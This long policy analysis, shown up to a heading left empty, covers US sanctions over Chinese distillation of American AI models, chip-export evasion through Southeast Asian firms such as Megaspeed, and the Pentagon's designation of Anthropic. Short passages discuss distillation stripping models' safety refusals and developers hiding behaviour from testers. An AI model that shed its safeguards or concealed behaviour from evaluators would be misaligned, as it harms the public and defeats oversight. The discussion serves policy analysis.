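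The US government responded over three days in April. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a sanctions bill, unanimously according to Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026). The next day Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, he promised that the administration would share information with American developers, help them coordinate their defences, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the copiers accountable. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

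None of this amounted to telling a developer that it would be listed unless it stopped by a certain date. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), came closest. As introduced, it would work in four steps:

1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department would identify foreign parties that had extracted capabilities from closed American models without permission, and those that had supplied the accounts.
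2. The department would publish a list of the parties that had carried out or directed such attacks.
3. Within 210 days, the committee that manages the Entity List would decide by majority vote whether to add parties responsible for new attacks, along with their majority-owned affiliates.
4. The president could impose blocking sanctions on any party the department had identified, but would not have to.

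The third step applies only to attacks made after the State Department finishes its first assessment. Overlooking earlier copying helps deterrence, because each developer could still avoid a listing by stopping. But if the department took all of its 180 days, only 30 days would remain before the vote deadline, and the committee could miss most of the later copying.

The bill defines an attack broadly. Breaking a model's terms of service can be enough, even without false accounts, and officials may infer the purpose from the volume and timing of the questions. The developer does not have to be Chinese, so the definition might cover a European university that trained a small model on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supports action against large-scale copying but wants the bill changed so that it does not discourage legitimate research.

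Just Security defends making the blocking sanctions optional because a president who can delay them, attach conditions to them or trade them away has bargaining power that automatic sanctions would not provide. This works only if developers believe the president might impose the sanctions, and in June they got good reason to doubt that.

### The listings that Commerce held back

Reuters' *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reported that in 2025 the interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List. The committee had also approved adding CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips, and more than 100 other companies. Commerce had not published the decisions and had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in over a decade. According to Reuters' sources, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for the list,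 had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese parties for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing.

The committee approved DeepSeek's listing before Anthropic published its figures, so those figures cannot have been the reason. A State Department official had already accused the company of helping China's military and of using shell companies to seek restricted chips, and stopping distillation would not have addressed either accusation.

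An approved but unpublished listing could be a powerful threat, because officials have finished the paperwork and could tell DeepSeek they will publish the decision if the copying continues. But according to Reuters, publication depended on relations with Beijing, which DeepSeek could do little about.

The model of a developer's choice gives a rough idea of how credible the threat needed to be. Suppose a listing would cost a developer $10 billion, the developer could avoid half of that loss by evading the sanctions, and copying would save it $500 million. The threat would then deter copying only if copying raised the chance of being listed by more than 10 percentage points. After June, a developer could reasonably estimate a much smaller increase.

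The bill would not necessarily have solved this problem. It requires the committee to vote on whether to list a company, but the delay in DeepSeek's case came after the committee had approved the listing.

In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its new Kimi K3, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent issued another warning that month. His department administers blocking sanctions, so he could threaten stronger measures than the Commerce Department could.

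In a joint advisory on 8 September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. The advisory recommended ways for American companies to protect themselves, but it cannot impose penalties.

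In late November, Commerce added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List because they might divert advanced chips, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports. None of the six accused developers was among them. So Commerce was willing to use the list again, at least against companies outside China.

The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass it and the Commerce Department to list the developers. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

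### Whether the copying continued

The accusation against Moonshot is the best public evidence that the April warnings failed. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, almost seven weeks after the White House memorandum. If Moonshot copied Fable 5, it did so after the State Department had named the company in its warnings to other governments.

The dates also limit how much Moonshot could have copied. US export controls blocked foreign access to Fable for much of June, and Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 by 22 July. A few weeks might be long enough to collect material for the last stages of training, but Moonshot must have developed most of the model before then.

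The number of accused companies doubled between February and September, but this does not show that copying grew. The agencies were describing conduct since 2024, and they may have discovered older campaigns by Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies and the American developers were probably looking harder too. The increase that Google reported came before the threats. Nobody appears to have published comparable counts from before and after April, and a developer that quietly stopped would not show up in a list of accusations. The public evidence suggests that at least one developer kept copying, but does not show whether copying overall rose or fell.

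Earlier research suggests that threats can work better than sanctions, but only when the target expects the government to follow through. The accused developers had little reason to expect this, and MiniMax's rapid growth in the first half of 2026 suggests that the accusations did not drive away many customers. The threat was vague, and the government had an obvious reason not to act, so this case is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a specific threat with a deadline.

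Better detection might deter copying more than harsher penalties would. American developers share little information about distillation because they are unsure how much antitrust law allows, according to a Bloomberg report that Just Security cites. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could remove much of that doubt by issuing guidance, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. In October, members of both parties proposed a bill that would have federal officials write guidance on distillation attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

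These measures could help even if the government never sanctions anyone. If an American company blocks copying sooner, the copier gains less, so a smaller threat may be enough to deter it. The measures would also give officials better evidence if they decided to list a developer.

### What sanctions would cost the United States

China could not easily retaliate against American AI developers, because they do little business there. It would do much more harm by restricting exports of critical minerals. Just Security cites research by the Center for Strategic and International Studies showing that the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which it needs for weapons and electronics.

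Beijing showed its willingness to retaliate on 22 June, days after the news about the delayed listings. China's Commerce Ministry barred exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to ten American entities, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). The ministry said it was responding to Washington's expansion of a list of Chinese military-industrial companies. Two of the ten, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are trying to build a rare-earth supply chain independent of China, so Beijing was using its control of the supply to hinder efforts to find an alternative.

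The clearest case of deterrence in this episode is China deterring the United States. If Reuters' sources are right, fear of Beijing's reaction kept more than 100 companies off the Entity List. China had specific minerals it could withhold, and American officials believed it would do so. Sanctions would benefit Anthropic and OpenAI by reducing copying, but Chinese retaliation would leave carmakers, chipmakers and defence contractors short of minerals.

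Chinese law could make sanctions harder to enforce. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals from carrying out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies, and lets those companies sue in Chinese courts. The law matters most for the plan's third phase. A cloud provider in Singapore with customers in China could face American sanctions if it kept serving DeepSeek and a Chinese lawsuit if it stopped. A provider without assets or business in China would face much less risk from a Chinese lawsuit. Others might drop DeepSeek quietly and give a commercial reason.

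Sanctions would also hurt American companies that use Chinese models. In its November report on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee found that firms from start-ups to large corporations were adopting open-weight Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as leading American ones. Much of this use is hard to track, because a company can download a model once, alter it and build it into other products under a new name.

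An Entity List entry would do limited damage to these users, but blocking sanctions could interrupt payments, hosting and licence agreements. American firms whose products already contain a blocked developer's model would also face difficult questions. The committee notes that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. As more customers sign such agreements, blocking sanctions will threaten more of the Chinese developers' revenue but also disrupt more American businesses.

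Washington could reduce the disruption by issuing general licences and giving companies time to switch models, but the sanctions would then take effect more slowly. If American customers had a year to leave, for example, a developer would expect to lose their payments more gradually.

### Beijing's reply and the charge of hypocrisy

The accused developers seem to have left most of the public reply to their government. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations*. In June a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and abusing the Entity List to hold back Chinese companies. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek*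 (2026) presented the reported delay as a possible step towards better relations. The Chinese government was unlikely to say anything else, so neither official statement is good evidence of what the developers did.

The charge of hypocrisy is stronger. American developers trained their own models on text and images from the internet, often without permission, and copyright owners have sued several of them. Just Security reports that after the February accusations, Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Musk's company xAI competes with Anthropic. By September, the US agencies were saying that Chinese developers had copied xAI's Grok models too.

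Just Security answers that the Chinese developers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that copyright owners can sue American developers in American courts. It also argues that the government's interest in keeping advanced capabilities from the Chinese military does not depend on whether American companies, including Anthropic, behaved well in getting their training data.

That answer is enough to justify a sanction, but it weakens the sanction as a deterrent. If the real worry is military use, a Chinese developer could stop copying and still be a target. The United States would also need other governments' help against account brokers and cloud providers abroad. The hypocrisy charge may make those governments reluctant to punish a practice they see as similar to what American companies did first.

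### Whether copied models are less safe

Just Security cites research suggesting that distillation can preserve a model's abilities while weakening its safeguards. A developer that collects a teacher model's answers to programming problems will collect few refusals of dangerous requests, so a student model trained on those answers may learn to program without learning to refuse. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios made a related complaint, but about guardrails meant to keep outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which have little to do with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

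Copying need not produce a model with weaker safeguards, because the developer can train the student to refuse dangerous requests, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. The origin of the safeguards matters less for an open-weight model, because users can remove them.

Copying probably does more harm by making dangerous abilities public sooner. The security agencies say it significantly shortens the time a Chinese developer needs to build a frontier model. If an open-weight model with strong hacking skills came out three months earlier because of copying, banks and software companies would have three months less to fix their systems. The House committee describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026, reportedly carried out with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case shows that such models can help criminals, but it doesn't show that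 distillation gave the DeepSeek model its skills or removed its safeguards.

Sanctions against copying could therefore delay some dangerous releases. But they would penalise a developer that copied a model but tested it privately for months, while sparing one that trained a dangerous model from scratch and published it immediately. Officials could correct this by making safeguards a condition of sanctions relief. The conditions Just Security suggests cover only copying, so a developer could meet them and still release the weights of a dangerous model.

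## Megaspeed and the routes around chip restrictions

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys advanced chips and rents out their computing power. It is the best known of the seven Southeast Asian companies that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in November 2026. A developer that can get computing through a company like Megaspeed would lose less from being listed, so the threat of a listing deters it less.

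### Megaspeed's business

Megaspeed was once a spinoff of the Chinese gaming company 7Road, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Using the company's accounts, Cheong and Liang (2026) report in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* that Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five markets outside Singapore by 2024. It ordered servers containing Nvidia chips, leased space for them in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, and sold customers access to the servers.

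One of Megaspeed's biggest customers was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. Reuters found that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing in Southeast Asia, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had pledged equipment to Apex in case it failed to deliver what it owed.

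Reuters saw internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion. That figure overstates the business because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who used the computing or whether Megaspeed had any export licences it needed, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The records do not show any hardware reaching China.

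Four orders for servers with Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips total 6,516 machines at about $244,000 each. That is a normal price for a server with eight chips, so the orders probably covered about 52,000 chips. One order was for 2,248 servers, and a separate agreement with Apex covers 2,248 "computing modules", so Megaspeed may have bought those servers specifically for Alibaba.

### From the first suspicion to the listing

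A week before the listing, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published an unusual joint timeline of the investigation. The table lists its events alongside some of the deals in Megaspeed's records.

| Date | What officials and Nvidia did | What Megaspeed recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opened an investigation | Monthly computing agreements with Apex worth $14–16 million each, late in the year |
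| March 2025 | | Apex deals worth $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion |
| May 2025 | Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records | A seven-year lease of data-centre capacity in Malaysia, worth $897 million |
| June 2025 | US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed; Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list | |
| July 2025 | | An $804 million order for 249 units with newer Nvidia chips |
| August 2025 | | A proposed $781 million deal for another Malaysian data centre |
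| November 2026 | Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List | |

The listing came 17 months after the inspection and between 22 months and almost three years after the investigation began. During that time Megaspeed could legally buy most American goods, and a Chinese company could rent its computing power.

Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed in June 2025 might have mattered more than the listing, but it did not stop the July order. Megaspeed placed that order with Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List since 2023. Aivres is American, so Commerce can't put it on the list. Nvidia now says it does not plan to sell to Aivres either.

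The reasons for the delay are disputed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that the Commerce Department stopped its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), most of this account comes from unnamed officials, and Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". The Treasury secretary publicly blamed the commerce secretary for not listing Megaspeed. President Trump replied that the commerce secretary was being careful not to upset China.

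Commerce finally listed Megaspeed less than two weeks after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang. He got his job back hours before the listing. Another company in the same business could conclude that Commerce would have left Megaspeed alone without the scandal, which weakens the listing as a deterrent.

The rule cites a "significant risk" that the seven companies are or will become involved in diversion, which means passing chips to unauthorised users or uses. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule does not find that any diversion occurred. Prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed by 1 December. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing.

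Critics also doubted whether the listing covered the chips. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and Commerce left out a footnote it often uses to extend a listing to foreign-made goods. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, asked whether Commerce could block the sales without it. Commerce answered that other rules already give it control over all advanced AI chips. Morrison Foerster partly supports this reading, noting that Commerce had just kept a rule that applies to foreign-made advanced chips worldwide.

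### Resale through third countries

The simplest way around the controls is to buy chips for a declared use in one country and then send them on to China. Nobody knows the scale of this smuggling, but Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

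The range is wide because the evidence consists mainly of court cases, sellers' advertisements and journalists' interviews. By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. If the charges are true, those cases provide a rough minimum, but they provide little information about sellers officials did not catch.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Sellers were asking about $490,000 for a server with eight of the newest chips, some 50 percent more than in the United States. At that price, $1 billion would buy roughly 16,000 chips, or about 65,000 a year if that pace continued. This is below Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate, but the newspaper's figure was a minimum.

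Megaspeed alone could change the smuggling estimate considerably. If all of the roughly 52,000 chips in its four server orders went to China, they would equal more than a third of the middle estimate for 2024. Any that stayed in Malaysia would add nothing to the smuggling total, though Alibaba might have used them anyway.

Smuggled chips are probably more useful for running models than for training the largest ones. In 2024 the American developer xAI put 100,000 H100s in one data centre. To match this, a Chinese developer would have needed most of the chips smuggled that year, by the middle estimate, but smugglers were selling in small lots to many buyers.

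Commerce responded in November 2026 by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule includes no country-specific evidence and doesn't establish that new licences would achieve more than better enforcement of the old controls. Smugglers could also move to a sixth country, although they would need new buyers, warehouses and paperwork there.

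#### Checking where chips are

A licence depends on what the buyer says it will do. Congress may add a technical check through the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. In November, supporters expected to attach it and other bills to the annual defence bill.

One way to check a chip's location is to have a trusted server send it a request that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A chip that replied to a server in Singapore within that time could not be in mainland China.

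The method wouldn't help with chips already sold without it. An owner could also disconnect a chip, which would look suspicious but wouldn't prove where it was. A location check doesn't identify the user either, so Megaspeed's servers could have passed every test in Malaysia while Alibaba trained models on them.

#### Enforcement staff

Officials still have to follow up on a failed check. In 2025, the Commerce Department reportedly had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. More inspectors would make smuggling riskier and would probably deter it better than harsher penalties.

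Staff shortages do not explain the Megaspeed case, however. By June 2025, Commerce had noticed suspicious activity, asked for records, visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. The next step was a decision by a senior official.

### New subsidiaries and the ownership rules

A listed company can also keep operating through a company that is not on the list, as the makers of the Predator spyware did. Governments try to prevent this by extending sanctions to businesses that a listed party owns.

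For blocking sanctions, the Treasury's 50 percent rule adds together the stakes of all blocked owners. If three blocked people each own 20 percent of a company, their combined stake is 60 percent, so the company is blocked too. If one of them sells to an unsanctioned cousin, the total falls to 40 percent and the company is no longer blocked, even if the other two still run it, because the rule is based on ownership, not control.

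Commerce adopted a similar rule for the Entity List in September 2025 and suspended it about six weeks later as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but Commerce extended it by two months, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). China suspended its own export controls on 16 American organisations for the same two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The rule is now part of trade negotiations, so a company planning around it has to guess how the next round will go.

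Without that rule, Commerce has to name each company. In November it listed seven, only four of them outside Singapore, but Megaspeed had seven foreign subsidiaries in 2024. At least three therefore seem to be missing from the list, unless Megaspeed has since closed or merged them. Even so, American suppliers will probably avoid those three, since Western companies were just as wary of the minority-owned affiliates of sanctioned Russian firms. But suppliers would not be as wary of a new company with a different name and shareholders.

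The ownership rule would have little effect on Alibaba, because it extends a listing from a company to its subsidiaries but not to its parent. Commerce listed Apex, so Alibaba can still buy American goods through its other subsidiaries wherever the general controls on China allow it.

### Renting computing abroad

Renting is probably the most important route for a frontier developer, because it provides large numbers of the newest chips in one place and was mostly legal until November 2026. Apex's $4.2 billion in advance payments is the best public evidence of the route's size. At $30,000 a chip, a typical price for an H100, it would buy 140,000 chips, the same as the middle estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. Rent also covers power, buildings and other equipment, so the real number would be lower.

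The November rule requires a licence for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, even if a data centre starts serving them after the chips arrive. A buyer can't avoid this requirement by building the chips into a foreign-made machine.

The rule's threshold of about 750 H100s is low enough to matter. In three months at ordinary efficiency, that many chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a tenth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

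A developer could try to spread its work over many small data centres. But the rule counts sites together if they are networked to work as a unit, and a large training run would normally need such a network. Work that doesn't need one, such as answering customers' questions or running small experiments, is easier to split, so the rule probably limits training more than everyday use.

The rule also depends on what the exporter knows. Johnson reports that it calls for exporters and data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including their indirect owners. But a cloud company may rent to a reseller that rents to a second reseller, and each has a financial reason not to ask many questions.

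The legal position of existing rentals is less certain. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deals "contestable". The rule's wording suggests that officials were more confident that they could withhold future shipments than that they could forbid the use of chips already installed. The threat of losing those shipments may be enough to make a data centre comply if it needs new chips every year or two.

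Chinese developers can also rent chips inside China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences to export some chips there. Under conditions published in the Federal Register, exports of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of the number sold for use in the United States, and the buyer must keep unauthorised parties from using it remotely. The second condition would seem to exclude listed developers such as Zhipu, but American officials would have to rely largely on Chinese cloud companies to enforce it inside China.

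### Which developers have moved

Jurisdiction-shopping means moving a company, its staff or its computing to a country where a restriction doesn't apply or nobody enforces it. People often predict that AI developers will do this if governments treat them harshly. There is good evidence that developers move their training and some evidence that smaller AI companies move their headquarters. Apparently no frontier developer has left its home country to escape a sanction.

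Chinese developers' move to training models abroad is well documented. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. That November, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, were training their latest models in Southeast Asia to use Nvidia chips. DeepSeek was an exception because it had collected a large stock of Nvidia chips in China before the controls tightened.

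These companies moved very little else. Their headquarters and most of their researchers and customers stayed in China. The chips were American, so the United States could still interfere with the supply, as it did in November 2026.

The best-known company to move its headquarters is Manus, which makes AI agents for tasks such as research and booking travel. It moved from China to Singapore in mid-2025, taking several dozen technical staff and dismissing most of the others. Manus had raised $75 million from investors led by the American firm Benchmark, and the US Treasury had asked whether the deal broke US limits on investment in Chinese AI. Manus also relied on American models. It therefore had good reasons to look less Chinese, although it had other commercial reasons to be in Singapore, such as reaching foreign customers.

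In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus for a reported $2 billion or more. The next month, China's Commerce Ministry announced a review of the deal. Manus had moved its head office and core staff, but its founders were still Chinese citizens and Beijing still claimed a say over technology developed in China.

Manus is an imperfect guide to what a frontier developer would do. It built its product on other companies' models, so it had no large training clusters to move. It also moved towards American capital and suppliers, whereas a developer trying to escape American sanctions would have to find a country that had advanced chips and was willing to annoy the US government.

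Staff may be harder to move than computing power. In early 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. A government that sees a developer as a national asset could also stop it from leaving.

The November rule makes relocating less useful because it depends on where a company's ultimate parent is based. To avoid the rule, a Chinese developer would have to sell or restructure the whole business, not just open an office in Singapore. But this test can be hard to apply. Megaspeed had been in Singapore for years, and US officials spent more than a year investigating its ownership.

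### Whether evasion defeats sanctions

One argument against sanctions listings is that they mostly enrich middlemen, because determined buyers still got what they needed. Megaspeed recorded billions of dollars in deals while under investigation, Alibaba rented chips it could not import, and Chinese open-weight models stayed within months of the frontier in cyber ability.

Defenders of the controls reply that evasion adds cost, delay and risk. The extra cost seems fairly small. A developer that bought a fifth of its chips from smugglers at a 50 percent premium would pay about 10 percent more for chips overall, which would matter little to a company expecting to gain billions from a new model.

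Delay is more serious. *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that after the November rule came out, Alibaba's chief executive said growth in its AI cloud business might slow from 53 percent to between 30 and 45 percent until the company's own chips were ready. If those are annual rates, the business would be 5 to 15 percent smaller after a year than it would have been at the old rate. Alibaba expects growth to pick up again by 2028, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Fast-growing businesses often slow down anyway, and a chief executive might prefer to blame Washington. Still, Alibaba would have had little reason to alarm its shareholders if it could easily replace the lost computing power.

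Whoever pays in advance bears the risk. Apex's agreement with Megaspeed runs until March 2028, 16 months after both companies were listed. Megaspeed may have trouble getting more chips for it, and a refundable deposit is worth little if the company holding it has spent the money and lost its suppliers. Apex's claim on Speedmatrix's equipment offers some protection, but moving that equipment could require an American licence.

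Evasion probably makes the threat of a listing much weaker but doesn't remove it. The effect also depends on timing. A developer in 2025 could expect to rent chips abroad for a year or more before anyone intervened. A developer making the same decision in 2027 will face licence requirements in five more countries, suppliers who have watched Nvidia go through a scandal, and perhaps chips that report their location. It may also have better Chinese chips to use instead.

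Middlemen may be easier to deter than developers. A company like Megaspeed depends entirely on American chips, is no government's national champion, and can lose its whole business to one listing. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said after the listing that his country did not want to be "used and abused as a conduit". If data-centre owners in the region expect a listing within months, fewer of them will take such customers, and developers will have fewer ways around the chip restrictions.

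Closing these routes does not by itself reward careful developers, because the November rule treats all large Chinese AI companies alike. Officials could change this by licensing some overseas computing for developers that let outsiders test their models before release. They have some room to do this because they review applications for the five countries case by case, but nothing suggests that they consider safety testing in those reviews.

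## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Entity List cannot include a US person, however reckless, but in 2026 the US government used other laws to blacklist Anthropic, an American frontier developer. The Pentagon threatened in February to label the company a "supply chain risk" and did so in March. It objected that Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and did not accuse the company of unsafe development.

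### The ultimatum and what followed

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Military users already had looser terms than ordinary customers and could, for example, use Claude in offensive cyber operations. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic dropped all but two of its remaining restrictions.

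In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The government then took three steps:

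- On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.
- About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and officials ordered its products out of Pentagon systems within 180 days.

Hegseth's announcement worked like secondary sanctions because it threatened third parties regardless of what they used Claude for. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised it. The formal designation was much narrower. It kept Anthropic out of defence work, but contractors could still use Claude for other customers, according to Justice Department statements reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

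### The government's case

Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. Soldiers need software that works in the middle of an operation. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior if it thought the military had violated one of its limits on use, and that the Pentagon might not find a hidden flaw in such an opaque system. He later said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but only if officials called to ask in real time. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

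In court, the government was more concerned that Anthropic could secretly train its own views into the next version of its model than that it could switch off a running one. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said at a hearing in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", and that the Pentagon had needed to act too quickly to use a milder measure. The government also argued that if it merely stopped buying from Anthropic, Claude could still reach military systems through other contractors.

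The Pentagon's supporters saw the dispute as a question of who is in charge. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology.

### The company's case

Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also said that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

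Anthropic said it could not do what Michael feared, because once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The two limits existed only in the contract. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation that the executive had questioned.

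Anthropic argued that a customer who distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it, and that the designation was punishment for speaking out. It pointed to the government's behavior. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security days before he called it a danger. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model.

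Anthropic has the stronger argument about models already running, since the government offered no evidence against its account. The dispute over future models is harder to judge, because testers can miss behavior that a developer has deliberately hidden. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic itself.

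### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the two laws have different routes for review. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company seeking review under the 2018 act must petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

| | 2010 procurement law | 2018 supply chain act |
|---|---|---|
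| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation and both directives | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2–1 |

In the August ruling, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the 2010 law covers covert sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Officials prepared the supporting memo one business day after Hegseth announced his decision.

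Four weeks later the appeals court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The 2018 act covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its use. CCIA, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority did not require bad intent and considered what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop "nefarious actors", and warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor able and willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

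The same appeals court had been stricter with the Pentagon in August, in a case about the Chinese company Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". It held that the government should have given Hesai notice and a chance to reply, though it left the label in place. In Anthropic's case, the panel accepted that the Pentagon could act immediately on grounds of urgency.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.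 The court does not appear to have decided by early December. The designation under the 2018 act therefore still keeps Claude out of defense contracts, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other federal business.

### What the designation cost, and whether Anthropic gave in

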